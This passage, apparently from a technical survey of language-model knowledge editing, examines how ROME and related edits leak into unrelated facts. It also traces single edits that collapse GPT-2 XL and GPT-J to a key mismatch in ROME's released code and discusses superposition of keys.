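The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just seen, and the added sentence contains the wrong answer. ROME's 14% should therefore be compared with the unedited GPT-2 XL's 52% on CounterFact+, not its 78% on the original test. ROME still lowers the score by 38 points, compared with two points on the original test. Constrained fine-tuning scores as the most specific editor, but its edits carry over to paraphrases much less often, so they have less effect that could leak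 into other questions.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the problem "loud facts". In GPT-2 Medium, they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican". The neighborhood score compares only two objects and would miss the higher scores for related words, so they added the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, D_KL(P ‖ P\*), where P is the unedited model's next-token distribution and P\* is the edited model's. Adding the edited statement to the prompt raised this divergence 22-fold for ROME on GPT-2 XL, but only 1.3-fold for constrained fine-tuning.

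The absolute values are strange. ROME's value of about 0.00003 is far too small for the shifts in the table. This would make sense if the code averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing. The sum would then be about 1.7. The ratios would be the same either way.

### Other facts about the same subject

Wang and colleagues tested both leaks on 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a similar dataset built from Wikidata. They first had GPT-4 remove questions whose answers an edit might reasonably change. For example, an edit that makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen might reasonably change his birthplace to Canada, but not his gender.

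The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the right object a higher probability than the edited one, before and after a ROME edit.

| Model | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7 → 11.9 | 62.0 → 30.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 → 29.4 | 64.3 → 52.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9 → 34.9 | 62.6 → 55.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8 → 15.1 | 58.3 → 8.8 |

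GPT-J gave the edited object a higher probability than the correct one in well over half of the cases in both tests, while the ordinary neighborhood score stayed near 80%. For questions about the same subject, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the correct answer.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen preliminary signs that edits leak less in larger models. The results for GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the table, don't support this. The two Llama models do much better on questions about other subjects, but edits still leak severely into other questions about the edited subject.

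Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured the same thing differently, by asking how much probability the edited object gets on questions where it is wrong. Their benchmark, EVOKE, gives these averages for GPT-J, in percent:

| Question | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other relation | 0.6 | 54.2 |
| Inference from the new fact | 0.3 | 41.0 |
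| Other subject, after the edited statement | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| Other subject, same relation | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The last row fits the mechanism well. ROME's key identifies a subject, so a question with the same relation but a different subject hardly triggers the edit. Plain fine-tuning has no such key, and it raised the figure in that row to 56.5%.

After an edit that changes Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, for example, one inference question is "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?", and the right answer is cheesesteaks. ROME raised the average probability of the right answers from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the edited model can make some use of the new fact. But the edited object (Philadelphia in this example) is even more probable than the right answer, which helps explain why edits that pass the standard tests so often fail at reasoning.

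Zhang and colleagues call this leakage editing overfit. They attribute it to the loss, which trains the model on one answer to one prompt and can be minimized by learning only to produce that answer whenever the subject appears.

### How attention spreads the edit

In later attention layers, the running vector at "Needle" supplies the information that later tokens receive from that position and helps determine how strongly they attend to it. The search for v\* can therefore make "Paris" more probable by increasing attention to "Needle", and some of that extra attention will remain when the question is about something else.

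Wang and colleagues found evidence in GPT-J that changes in attention contribute to this leakage. They ran the unedited model on the test questions, saved its attention weights and inserted them into the edited model, ten neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the edited object's probability by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. Restoring only one attention weight per head, from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the subject, worked almost as well as restoring all of them.

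The size of the shift in attention also correlated with how badly an edit leaked, at 0.49 for questions about other subjects and 0.62 for questions about other relations of the same subject. The length of the edited vector correlated more weakly, at 0.01 and 0.31.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra attention is a side effect or something the edit needs. They repeated 100 ROME edits on GPT-2 XL with the gradient through the attention weights blocked, so the search could optimize what later tokens read from the subject but not how much they attended to it. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability of at least 95%. The table splits the edits by whether they reached that level. Specificity here means the score on other subjects after the edited statement, and all figures are percentages.

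| Edits | Search | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 95% without the attention gradient | Ordinary ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | Gradient blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Did not reach it | Ordinary ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | Gradient blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

ROME apparently needs the extra attention to edit some facts, but for many others the search adds it only because nothing penalizes it.

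Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, go further and argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work only because of excess attention. They trained a mask that sets the same small share of entries in the edited matrix to zero for every edit. The mask reversed most edits, which they attribute to the loss of excess attention in later layers. When they applied it before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

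That drop can't be attributed to attention alone, because the masked weights may do other work that an edit needs. Still, it is consistent with the blocked-gradient experiment, in which many edits failed without the extra attention. If Holmov and colleagues are right, any remedy that restricts attention also weakens the edit itself.

### Adding terms to the search

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to the loss for v\* that penalises the KL divergence between an attention head's old and new attention weights. The penalty applies only to heads that attend to the subject's last token more than any head in that layer did before the edit. Applying it to every head worked less well.

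| Model and editor | Same subject | Other subject, after the edited statement | Paraphrase score | Probability of the new answer on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 11.9 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 27.8 | 49.4 | 96.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 29.4 | 52.2 | 99.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME with SADR | 47.7 | 58.5 | 96.9 | 47.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe SADR's effect on editing as minimal, which is fair for the paraphrase score. The last column shows a larger effect: when the wording changes, how strongly the model favors the new fact drops by 17 to 23 points. In return, SADR recovers less than a quarter of what GPT-J lost on questions about the same subject. It also raises the time per edit on GPT-J from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds.

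SADR brought a modest gain in free generation when nine people compared texts from models edited with and without it. Against plain ROME, they preferred SADR's text for fluency in 52% of comparisons and ROME's in 33%. For specificity, they preferred SADR's text in 28% and ROME's in 18%, and the rest were ties.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses a different target for the search. An unedited model can often use a new fact correctly when the prompt states it, so LTI puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question and records what the model does. It then searches for a value that makes the edited model behave the same way without the added sentence. The search compares the two models' vectors at the subject's last token in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J) and their output probabilities at the end of the prompt. A third term in the objective still rewards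 the new answer.

LTI lowered the edited object's average probability in GPT-J from 54.2% to 10.2% on same-subject questions and from 41.0% to 11.1% on inference questions. It also lowered the paraphrase score by three points, to 96.3%. The first two changes are larger improvements than SADR's, though the two papers use different tests.

But LTI only partly restored the right answer, whose probability on same-subject questions rose from 1.8% to 3.5%, about half its value before the edit. LTI also helped less on Llama 2 7B, where the edited object's probability on such questions fell from 21.8% to 14.3%. The method needs a model that answers according to the fact stated after "Imagine that". If the model answers from its training instead, the search has no useful target to match.

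A simpler remedy is to put other facts about the subject into the loss. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write such statements and added five per edit to MEMIT's search. Results improved on all four kinds of question in EVOKE. Adding paraphrases of the edited fact instead worsened results on all four, presumably because it taught the model to give the new answer after even more wordings. Using other facts requires someone to supply correct ones for every subject, and the loss protects only what those facts represent.

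Changing the least-squares step might also help, but the evidence is limited. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editor of the same name and tests 100 single edits of well-known subjects. On questions about the subject's other relations, AlphaEdit scored 59.7%, SUIT 50.0% and MEMIT 22.0%. When the question used another name for the subject, MEMIT scored 13% and the other two scored 100%, so many of MEMIT's edits may have failed.

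### Editing after the relation words

A key taken from a token before the relation cannot depend on the relation. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead take the key from the last token of the prompt, after both the subject and the relation. Their method, RETS, edits layer 36 of GPT-2 XL instead of layer 18, because they found that information about the relation builds up at that last token until about layer 36.

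The new position creates the opposite problem. Prompts that ask the same question about different subjects now have similar keys, so an edit to the Space Needle's location can move other landmarks too. RETS counters this by adding more protected keys to the covariance:

C′ = C + KₚKₚᵀ

The columns of Kₚ are keys from the last tokens of 20,000 CounterFact prompts. The update is otherwise ROME's formula with C′ in place of C. On GPT-2 XL, the extra keys raised specificity for other subjects from 35.1% to 68.6%.

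The comparison below is for single edits on GPT-2 XL. ROME's figures come from 10,000 records and the other two rows from 1,000.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 94.9 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 79.3 |

ROME's same-subject scores are higher in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues' (48.5% on GPT-J, compared with 11.9%). Liu and colleagues count the unedited model's top prediction as the right answer, so every right answer starts with a high probability and is harder to displace. MEMIT's lead over ROME may be partly due to weaker edits, since its efficacy and paraphrase scores are lower.

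RETS preserves the subject's other relations, as it was designed to. In one example, ROME and RETS both changed the model's answer for the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. ROME also changed his club to Shanghai Shenhua, while RETS left it as FC Barcelona.

Compared with ROME, the method loses 25 points on paraphrases and about seven on other subjects. The loss on other subjects could be larger in practice, because the protected prompts come from the same collection as the test. Fluency also fell, from 622.6 with ROME to 577.4. The extra protected keys caused this drop, since fluency was 626.1 without them.

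Liu and colleagues trace these losses to the keys. At the last token of the prompt, keys for the same relation with different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, while keys for paraphrases of one question had only 0.39. Good keys would be more similar across paraphrases than across subjects. ROME's key, by contrast, stays nearly the same for any wording that repeats the subject's name.

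### Gated updates

A rank-one update also has no threshold, so even a slight overlap with its row lets a proportional share of e through. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, replace this proportional response with a gate that can close completely. For each edit i, they train an address aᵢ, which determines when the edit applies, and a vector uᵢ, which carries the new fact. The layer then computes

output = Wk + Σᵢ gᵢ(k) uᵢ

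gᵢ(k) = φ(αᵢ(aᵢᵀk / ‖k‖ − τᵢ))

The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for low inputs. τᵢ sets the gate's threshold and αᵢ sets its steepness. If gᵢ were just the overlap aᵢᵀk, each edit would be an ordinary rank-one update.

The address represents the whole request, including the relation. The researchers train the gate to open for paraphrases and to stay closed for unrelated prompts and for questions about other relations of the same subject. They then adjust the addresses on the model's own output, because its internal vectors there differ from those on prepared prompts.

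In a test that gave each question a set of same-subject alternatives, the trained addresses matched the question to the right request 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the model's untrained vectors. This is the most direct evidence that ALOE can distinguish relations, but it covers only the addresses. The paper doesn't separately report how often the edited model answers same-subject questions correctly.

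On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and three datasets, efficacy ranged from 95.5% to 99.9%, and locality (how often the output on out-of-scope prompts stayed the same) from 98.1% to 100%. ROME did far worse on locality, but this was measured after each model had received between 839 and 1,301 edits, so we can infer little from the comparison about how much a single ROME edit leaks.

ALOE's gates also stay closed for many questions that the edit should affect, and generalization was only 21.7% to 47.2%. In a sample of 256 facts from Llama 3.1 8B, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings. ALOE is also less simple than a weight edit, because the gates are new components that cannot be merged into W, and Li and colleagues note that the gates need more storage with every edit.

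## Single edits that destroy the model, and how the cause was found, 2024

A leaking edit puts wrong answers into some sentences, but the model can still write coherently. In early 2024, researchers found facts for which a single ROME edit left GPT-2 XL or GPT-J unable to write anything meaningful. It took about half a year to trace the cause to ROME's released code rather than its mathematics.

### January: models that break all at once

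Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how many edits one model can take. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and edited each sample into a model one fact at a time. About every ten edits, they checked whether the model still recalled earlier edits and could still do four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

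Models edited with ROME declined slowly at first, until a single edit broke them. They then forgot nearly all previously edited facts, failed the language tasks and stopped responding properly to further edits. This happened after as few as 100 edits in some runs and as many as 1,000 in others.

To test whether the accumulation of earlier edits was causing models to break, Gupta and colleagues took the facts at which models had broken and made each one the first edit to a fresh model. The fresh models broke too, and the researchers called these edits *disabling edits*. After a disabling edit, the edited matrix was an average normalized distance of 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ from its original weights, compared with 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ after a normal edit. The paper describes the gap as three orders of magnitude, though the ratio is closer to 400.

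They concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". MEMIT did not have the problem, since a fact that had broken a model late in a MEMIT sequence did no such harm as the first edit. They guessed that changing a single layer makes a model less stable than spreading the change over several. (MEMIT also treats the new pair as a soft constraint, which limits the size of the update.)

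The disabling edits had all succeeded, in that the broken models still ranked the new answer above the old one on the edit prompt. This didn't fit the idea that these facts were too hard for ROME.

### February: collecting the cases

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to test the model after each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits, because running a set of benchmarks each time would take far too long. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and fifty sentences were enough to compute it. A perplexity of 68 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 68 equally likely tokens for each prediction.

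Researchers tested whether perplexity could stand in for benchmarks by making 23 damaged versions of each of three models, with perplexities from nearly normal to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity did worse on the benchmarks. The researchers then counted any edited model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed.

ROME edits from CounterFact caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the worst edit for each model. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers to a question about everyday physics. In HellaSwag, it chooses among four continuations of a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. The benchmark figures are percentages of correct answers before and after the edit.

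| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

All three models fell to roughly the level of guessing. The two GPT models were even worse than guessing at predicting text. They choose from about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would yield a perplexity of about 50,000, lower than theirs.

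The collapses are rare, which helps explain why nobody had reported them in 2022. At a rate of 77 in 21,919, Meng and colleagues' main test of 7,500 facts on GPT-2 XL would contain about 26 collapses, too few to change an average noticeably. The rate also fits the January experiments. A random sequence of edits to GPT-J should reach its first disabling edit after about 260 facts on average.

The usual measures can also miss a collapse. Yang and colleagues compared two edits to GPT-2 XL. One changed the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto and left the model intact, with a perplexity of 68. The other changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft and raised the perplexity to 6,275. Yet the collapsed model had a perfect locality score, while the intact one scored zero. The collapsed model also scored higher on consistency (69.1 against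 43.7) and only slightly lower on fluency (612 against 643).

In the two GPT models, the subjects of the destructive edits were nearly all single, common words at the very start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft", "Canada", "Flickr" and "Arthur". Almost the same edits broke both models. The three models' lists of destructive edits cover 107 different facts, and Llama's 21 harmed neither GPT model, so edits to 76 facts must have broken both.

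The subjects on Llama's list were quite different, mostly names that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Joe Garagiola Sr."

Yang and colleagues then tried to produce more cases. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false facts about well-known one-word subjects, each placed at the start of its prompt. About a third of these edits (469) raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000, roughly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. This strongly suggested a link between such prompts and collapse, but didn't yet explain it. In a comparison of two edits to Llama 2, the weights also changed much more in the model that collapsed, consistent with the January result.

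### March: two kinds of key in one formula

Gupta and colleagues, who wrote the January paper, had meanwhile kept looking for the cause. In *Rebuilding ROME*, they made thousands of single edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and recorded the size of each Δ. The edits fell into two clusters, one with far larger Δs than the other. ROME's objective did not explain the large ones, so they checked the released code and found that it computes a different formula from the one in the ROME paper.

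The difference lies in the keys. ROME's averaged key k\* is the prefixed key. Let k₀ be the unprefixed key, which the subject has in the bare prompt. Then the two formulas are:

| Formula in the paper | Formula in the released code |
|---|---|
| Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) | Δ = (v\* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k₀) |

The code uses the prefixed key for the row, the unprefixed key for the residual, and both in the denominator. This hardly matters for most facts, because the two keys are similar.

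The paper's formula divides by the squared length of the whitened key, which is always positive. The code divides by the dot product of two different whitened keys. When the keys are not similar, this product can be negative or zero, and a value close to zero makes Δ enormous.

The released formula still installs the new value exactly for the unprefixed key. Multiplying its Δ by k₀ cancels the denominator, however small, and leaves v\* − Wk₀. This resolves the puzzle from January, because the efficacy test uses the bare prompt, for which the edited layer gives exactly the intended output even if its other outputs are useless.

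The two-dimensional example from the derivation shows this. W is the identity matrix, C = diag(4, 1), k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (1, 3). Suppose the subject's unprefixed key is k₀ = (−3.9, 1).

The row is C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), as before. The denominator is 0.25 · (−3.9) + 1 = 0.025, whereas the paper's formula gave 1.25. The residual is (1, 3) − (−3.9, 1) = (4.9, 2). Together they give

Δ = [[49, 196], [20, 80]]

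instead of [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]].

| Key | Output wanted | With the paper's formula | With the released formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprefixed (−3.9, 1) | (1, 3) | (−3.9, 1.04) | (1, 3) |
| Prefixed (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (246, 101) |
| Stored (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (50, 20) |
| Stored (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (196, 81) |

The released formula appears to work perfectly on the bare prompt but fails badly everywhere else, and the total squared disturbance of the five stored keys rises from 3.2 to 56,020. The paper's own formula may also have a problem, since it barely changes the output for the unprefixed key (first row).

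Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs, r-ROME and p-ROME. The first uses the prefixed key throughout, as the ROME paper describes, and the second uses the unprefixed key throughout. They tested both on 5,000 CounterFact facts with GPT-J, first as separate edits and then all in sequence on one model.

| Setting | Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits | Released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
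| | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| 5,000 in sequence | Released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| | r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| | p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

For separate edits, the repair makes a modest difference on GPT-J and a negligible one on GPT-2 XL, where the released code scores 89.35 and r-ROME scores 89.18. The results from 2022 therefore still hold.

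When edits are applied in sequence, the released code ends up near 50% on every measure, the score expected from choosing randomly between the old and new objects. This may also explain the efficacy of about 54% that *EvoEdit* and *ACE* report for ROME. The repaired versions avoid the sudden collapse, but their specificity still declines gradually as edits accumulate.

### June: why only certain facts

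Mixing the keys affects every edit, but fewer than one in 200 edits breaks a GPT model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, had independently found the same discrepancy and then investigated how the edits that break a model differ from the rest. They split Δ into numerator and denominator and compared the collapse cases from February with 1,000 normal facts.

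In GPT-2 XL, the numerator was only about twice as large in collapse cases as in normal ones, averaging 169 and 80. The denominator averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator for each group gives an update about 500 times as large in the collapse cases, close to the ratio of 400 from January.

The researchers also tested C-ROME, a version that uses prefixed keys throughout and makes the same repair as r-ROME. The last three columns give the highest perplexity for each model's collapse cases.

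| Model | Denominator, normal facts | Denominator, collapse cases | Unedited | Released code | C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

(The paper's appendix lists a maximum of 179,186 for GPT-2 XL, in line with February's figure, so 26,085 is probably not the worst value these edits can produce.)

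The small denominators come from the subject's position. If "Canada" is a single token and opens the prompt, its unprefixed key is a first-token key. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, first tokens have keys unlike those of any later token. Any prefix moves "Canada" out of the first position and gives it an ordinary key, so k\* and k₀ are far apart.

To check this, Yang and colleagues looked at the first tokens of normal prompts in GPT-2 XL and found the same strange keys as in the subjects of disabling edits. When they put random text in front of the collapse prompts, those subjects' keys looked normal. A subject of several tokens is safe even at the start of a prompt, because ROME takes the key from the subject's last token. The zsRE questions usually begin with a question word, which would explain why ROME edits from that dataset did not break GPT-J in February.

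First-token keys are also nearly identical to one another. At GPT-2 XL's edited layer, their average distance from their common centre was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The two groups showed no clear difference in spread up to about layer 8, after which the first-token keys quickly converged.

Edits that break GPT models don't break Llama 2, Mistral or Llama 3, because their tokenizers put a special start token before every text, so the subject is never in the first position. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, editing the same facts broke all three models.

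### What makes the first token different

Yang and colleagues did not explain the strange keys beyond noting that a first token can attend only to itself. They found no such anomaly in T5's encoder, where the first token can attend to later ones. Research on attention, most of it published later, explains much of the anomaly.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the first token's running vector become very large in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B, the largest reaches about 2,600, while a typical entry is 0.2. These values often appear after a single layer and hardly depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero ruined Llama 2 7B, but replacing them with their averages did no harm, so they seem to act as constants. Much of the attention from later tokens goes to the token that carries these values, a pattern researchers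 call an *attention sink*.

Massive activations would make first-token keys nearly identical. If a few huge, fixed entries dominate the running vector, the rescaling before the MLP shrinks the other entries to almost nothing, including those that distinguish "Canada" from "Minecraft". This link to ROME is an inference, but it fits the sudden convergence that Yang and colleagues saw. It fits less well with their report that first-token keys don't converge in Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3, which also have massive activations. The conflict would disappear if they made that measurement with the start token in place and counted the word after it as the first token.

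How a model distinguishes the first token from the others depends on its architecture. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that the first MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) turns the vector for position one into a signal with a few very large entries. Giving the first token the vector for position two cut the average attention it received from 56% to 2%, while blanking out the word itself changed almost nothing.

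Yang and colleagues had tried the same swap while making disabling edits to GPT-2 XL, but the effect was weaker. Average perplexity fell from 19,878 to 1,398, but even the mildest case stayed above 1,000, so the position vector doesn't explain all of the damage in the larger model. The swap did not help in GPT-J or Llama 2. This is to be expected because these models use position only to adjust how strongly tokens attend to one another, and a token that can attend only to itself gives itself all its attention, whatever its position.

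Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that, in Llama and Mistral models, the first attention layer marks the first token and a neuron in a later MLP layer responds to the mark by adding very large values. When a text repeats one token many times, the attention layer wrongly marks the repeats too, because it averages over copies of the same token and the result is much like a lone first token.

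This might explain an exception in GPT-J, where a few disabling edits had subjects such as "Jackson Jackson". The last token of that subject comes second, but it can attend only to itself and another "Jackson". The two tokens differ slightly because the second includes a space. Yona and colleagues found that tokens that are only similar can also trigger the effect, though they used longer sequences and did not study GPT-J.

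*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations to one layer, mainly to its MLP. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes research on the mechanism as limited.

### Llama 2 and the full stop

Yang and colleagues did not pursue Llama 2's 21 collapse cases because they were rare and broke none of the other models tested. Sun and colleagues' work on massive activations suggests an explanation. In Llama 2 7B, they found these activations both at the start of the text and at the first full stop or line break.

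In a bare prompt about "Call Cobbs, Jr.", the subject's last token is the first full stop in the text, so it should carry massive activations and have an abnormal key. The examples of ROME's prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* all end in a full stop, as in "He is a." After such a prefix, the full stop in "Jr." is the second in the text, and its key should be ordinary. The keys with and without a prefix would then differ as much as they do for "Canada" in GPT-2 XL.

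This explanation also fits the fact that these edits don't destroy GPT-2 XL, because GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token. Mistral 7B has them at punctuation in general, including full stops, so a prefix might make less difference in that model. A simple test would be to recompute the prefixed keys using prefixes without a full stop. If the explanation is right, the small denominators should disappear.

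### Consistent keys stop the collapse but often lose the edit

The repaired formula protects the model, but the edit then rarely works on these facts. With C-ROME, only 4 of GPT-2 XL's 77 collapse cases (5.19%) gave the new answer on the bare prompt. The edit fails because it barely changes the output for the unprefixed key. In the toy example, the paper's formula moves that output by 0.04, which is 2% of the intended change of 2. The share may be smaller in GPT-2 XL. If the correct denominator for these facts is near the normal 9.60, a bare prompt gets about 0.04 / 9.60, or 0.4%, of the residual.

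To fix this, Yang and colleagues propose putting one of the editing prefixes before the prompt whenever someone asks the edited model about such a subject. The table gives C-ROME's success in percent.

| Model | Edit prompt, bare | Edit prompt, with prefix | Paraphrases, with prefix | Paraphrases, normal facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100.0 | 16.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
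| Llama 2 7B | 18.7 | 91.3 | 29.4 | 46.7 |

With the prefix, edits succeed on the edit prompt, but they still do much worse on paraphrases than edits of normal facts do. (The paraphrase figures are far below those in *Rebuilding ROME* even for normal facts, so the two papers evidently count successes differently.) Users of the model must also know which subjects need a prefix. For the GPT models, a permanent start token like Llama's would probably be more convenient, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

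p-ROME would instead install the new answer for "Canada" at the start of a text, but the edit would mostly fail when other words came first. Because first-token keys are nearly identical, the edit might also affect the first token of every other text. *Rebuilding ROME* gives no separate results for subjects like "Canada", and they are too few to noticeably affect its averages.

In 2026, Benz and colleagues tested three facts that the earlier studies had not used and reproduced the collapse with one of them. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity 50-fold. Perplexity barely changed after an edit about Sri Lanka, whose name opens the prompt but takes more than one token, or after an edit to Germany's capital with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt. The team used the EasyEdit library, where the method listed as ROME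 could still destroy a model two years after the cause was known. The library offers the repaired version separately as R-ROME, and switching to it brought the China edit's measurements back to normal.

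## Why edits interfere with stored facts: overlapping keys, 2024 to 2026

With consistent keys, ROME rarely breaks a model in one step, but it still changes outputs that it should preserve. For any other key kⱼ, the edit moves the layer's output by

Δkⱼ = p e, where p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The edited key has p = 1, so it receives all of e. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stored key (1, 0) had p = 0.2, which gave the disturbance of 0.4. A negative p moves the output away from the new value.

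An edit leaves the output unchanged only for keys with p = 0, which are those orthogonal to k\* in the whitened space. These keys need not be orthogonal to k\* in the ordinary sense. In the same example, the key (4, −1) has a dot product of 3 with k\* = (1, 1) but 0 with C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), so the edited matrix still maps it to (4, −1).

### More keys than dimensions

At most three directions in three-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another. Similarly, a network that represents more items than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Researchers had observed superposition in toy networks before *Knowledge in Superposition* tested for it among the keys of real language models.

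For a memory with n keys of N entries each, some of this interference follows from algebra alone. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over these keys, and let k\* be one of them. ROME's update minimises the total squared disturbance, and at that minimum

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² = 1 / L, where L = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

The edited key contributes 1 to this sum, so the other keys together contribute 1/L − 1. L is at most 1, and its values for all n keys add up to N. The average L is therefore N/n, which is below 1 when there are more keys than dimensions, so some edits must disturb other keys. No other update that installs the new value exactly avoids this.

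In GPT-2 XL, N is 6,400. If the layer held 12,800 keys, a typical L would be ½, and the squares of p for the other 12,799 keys would sum to 1. If that total were spread evenly, each p would be about 0.009 in size, but one key could also have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. The algebra fixes only the total, so measurements on real models are needed to show how it is distributed.

### Overlaps measured in eleven models

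*Knowledge in Superposition* computed p for every pair of subjects from 128 CounterFact facts that all the tested models completed correctly. It did this at every layer of 11 models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, plus GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of pairs that overlapped strongly.

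The long tail of overlaps is more informative about the models than the peak at zero. Whitening removes correlations between the entries of a key, so it makes most overlaps small by construction, provided that subject keys resemble the Wikipedia keys used for C. This also helps explain why the angles between whitened keys in the two Llama 3 models clustered around 90 degrees while those between unwhitened keys did not.

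*Knowledge in Superposition* summarises the overlap distributions by their kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and it was lower in later layers. The paper interprets higher kurtosis as weaker superposition. However, kurtosis stays the same if every overlap shrinks by the same factor, so it can't show by itself how much interference there is. A high value could mean that most pairs barely interfere while a few interfere almost completely.

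The strongest overlaps in the first layer (layer 0) look like this:

| Edited subject | Other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud | Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 | Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov | Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

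With p = 1, an edit at this layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French must also change Bukovsky's to French. The coefficient also depends on which subject is edited, because its formula divides by the length of that subject's whitened key. In GPT-2 Small, editing Mac OS X 10.1 passes 94% of the change to Windows 8.1, but editing Windows 8.1 passes only 82% to Mac OS X 10.1.

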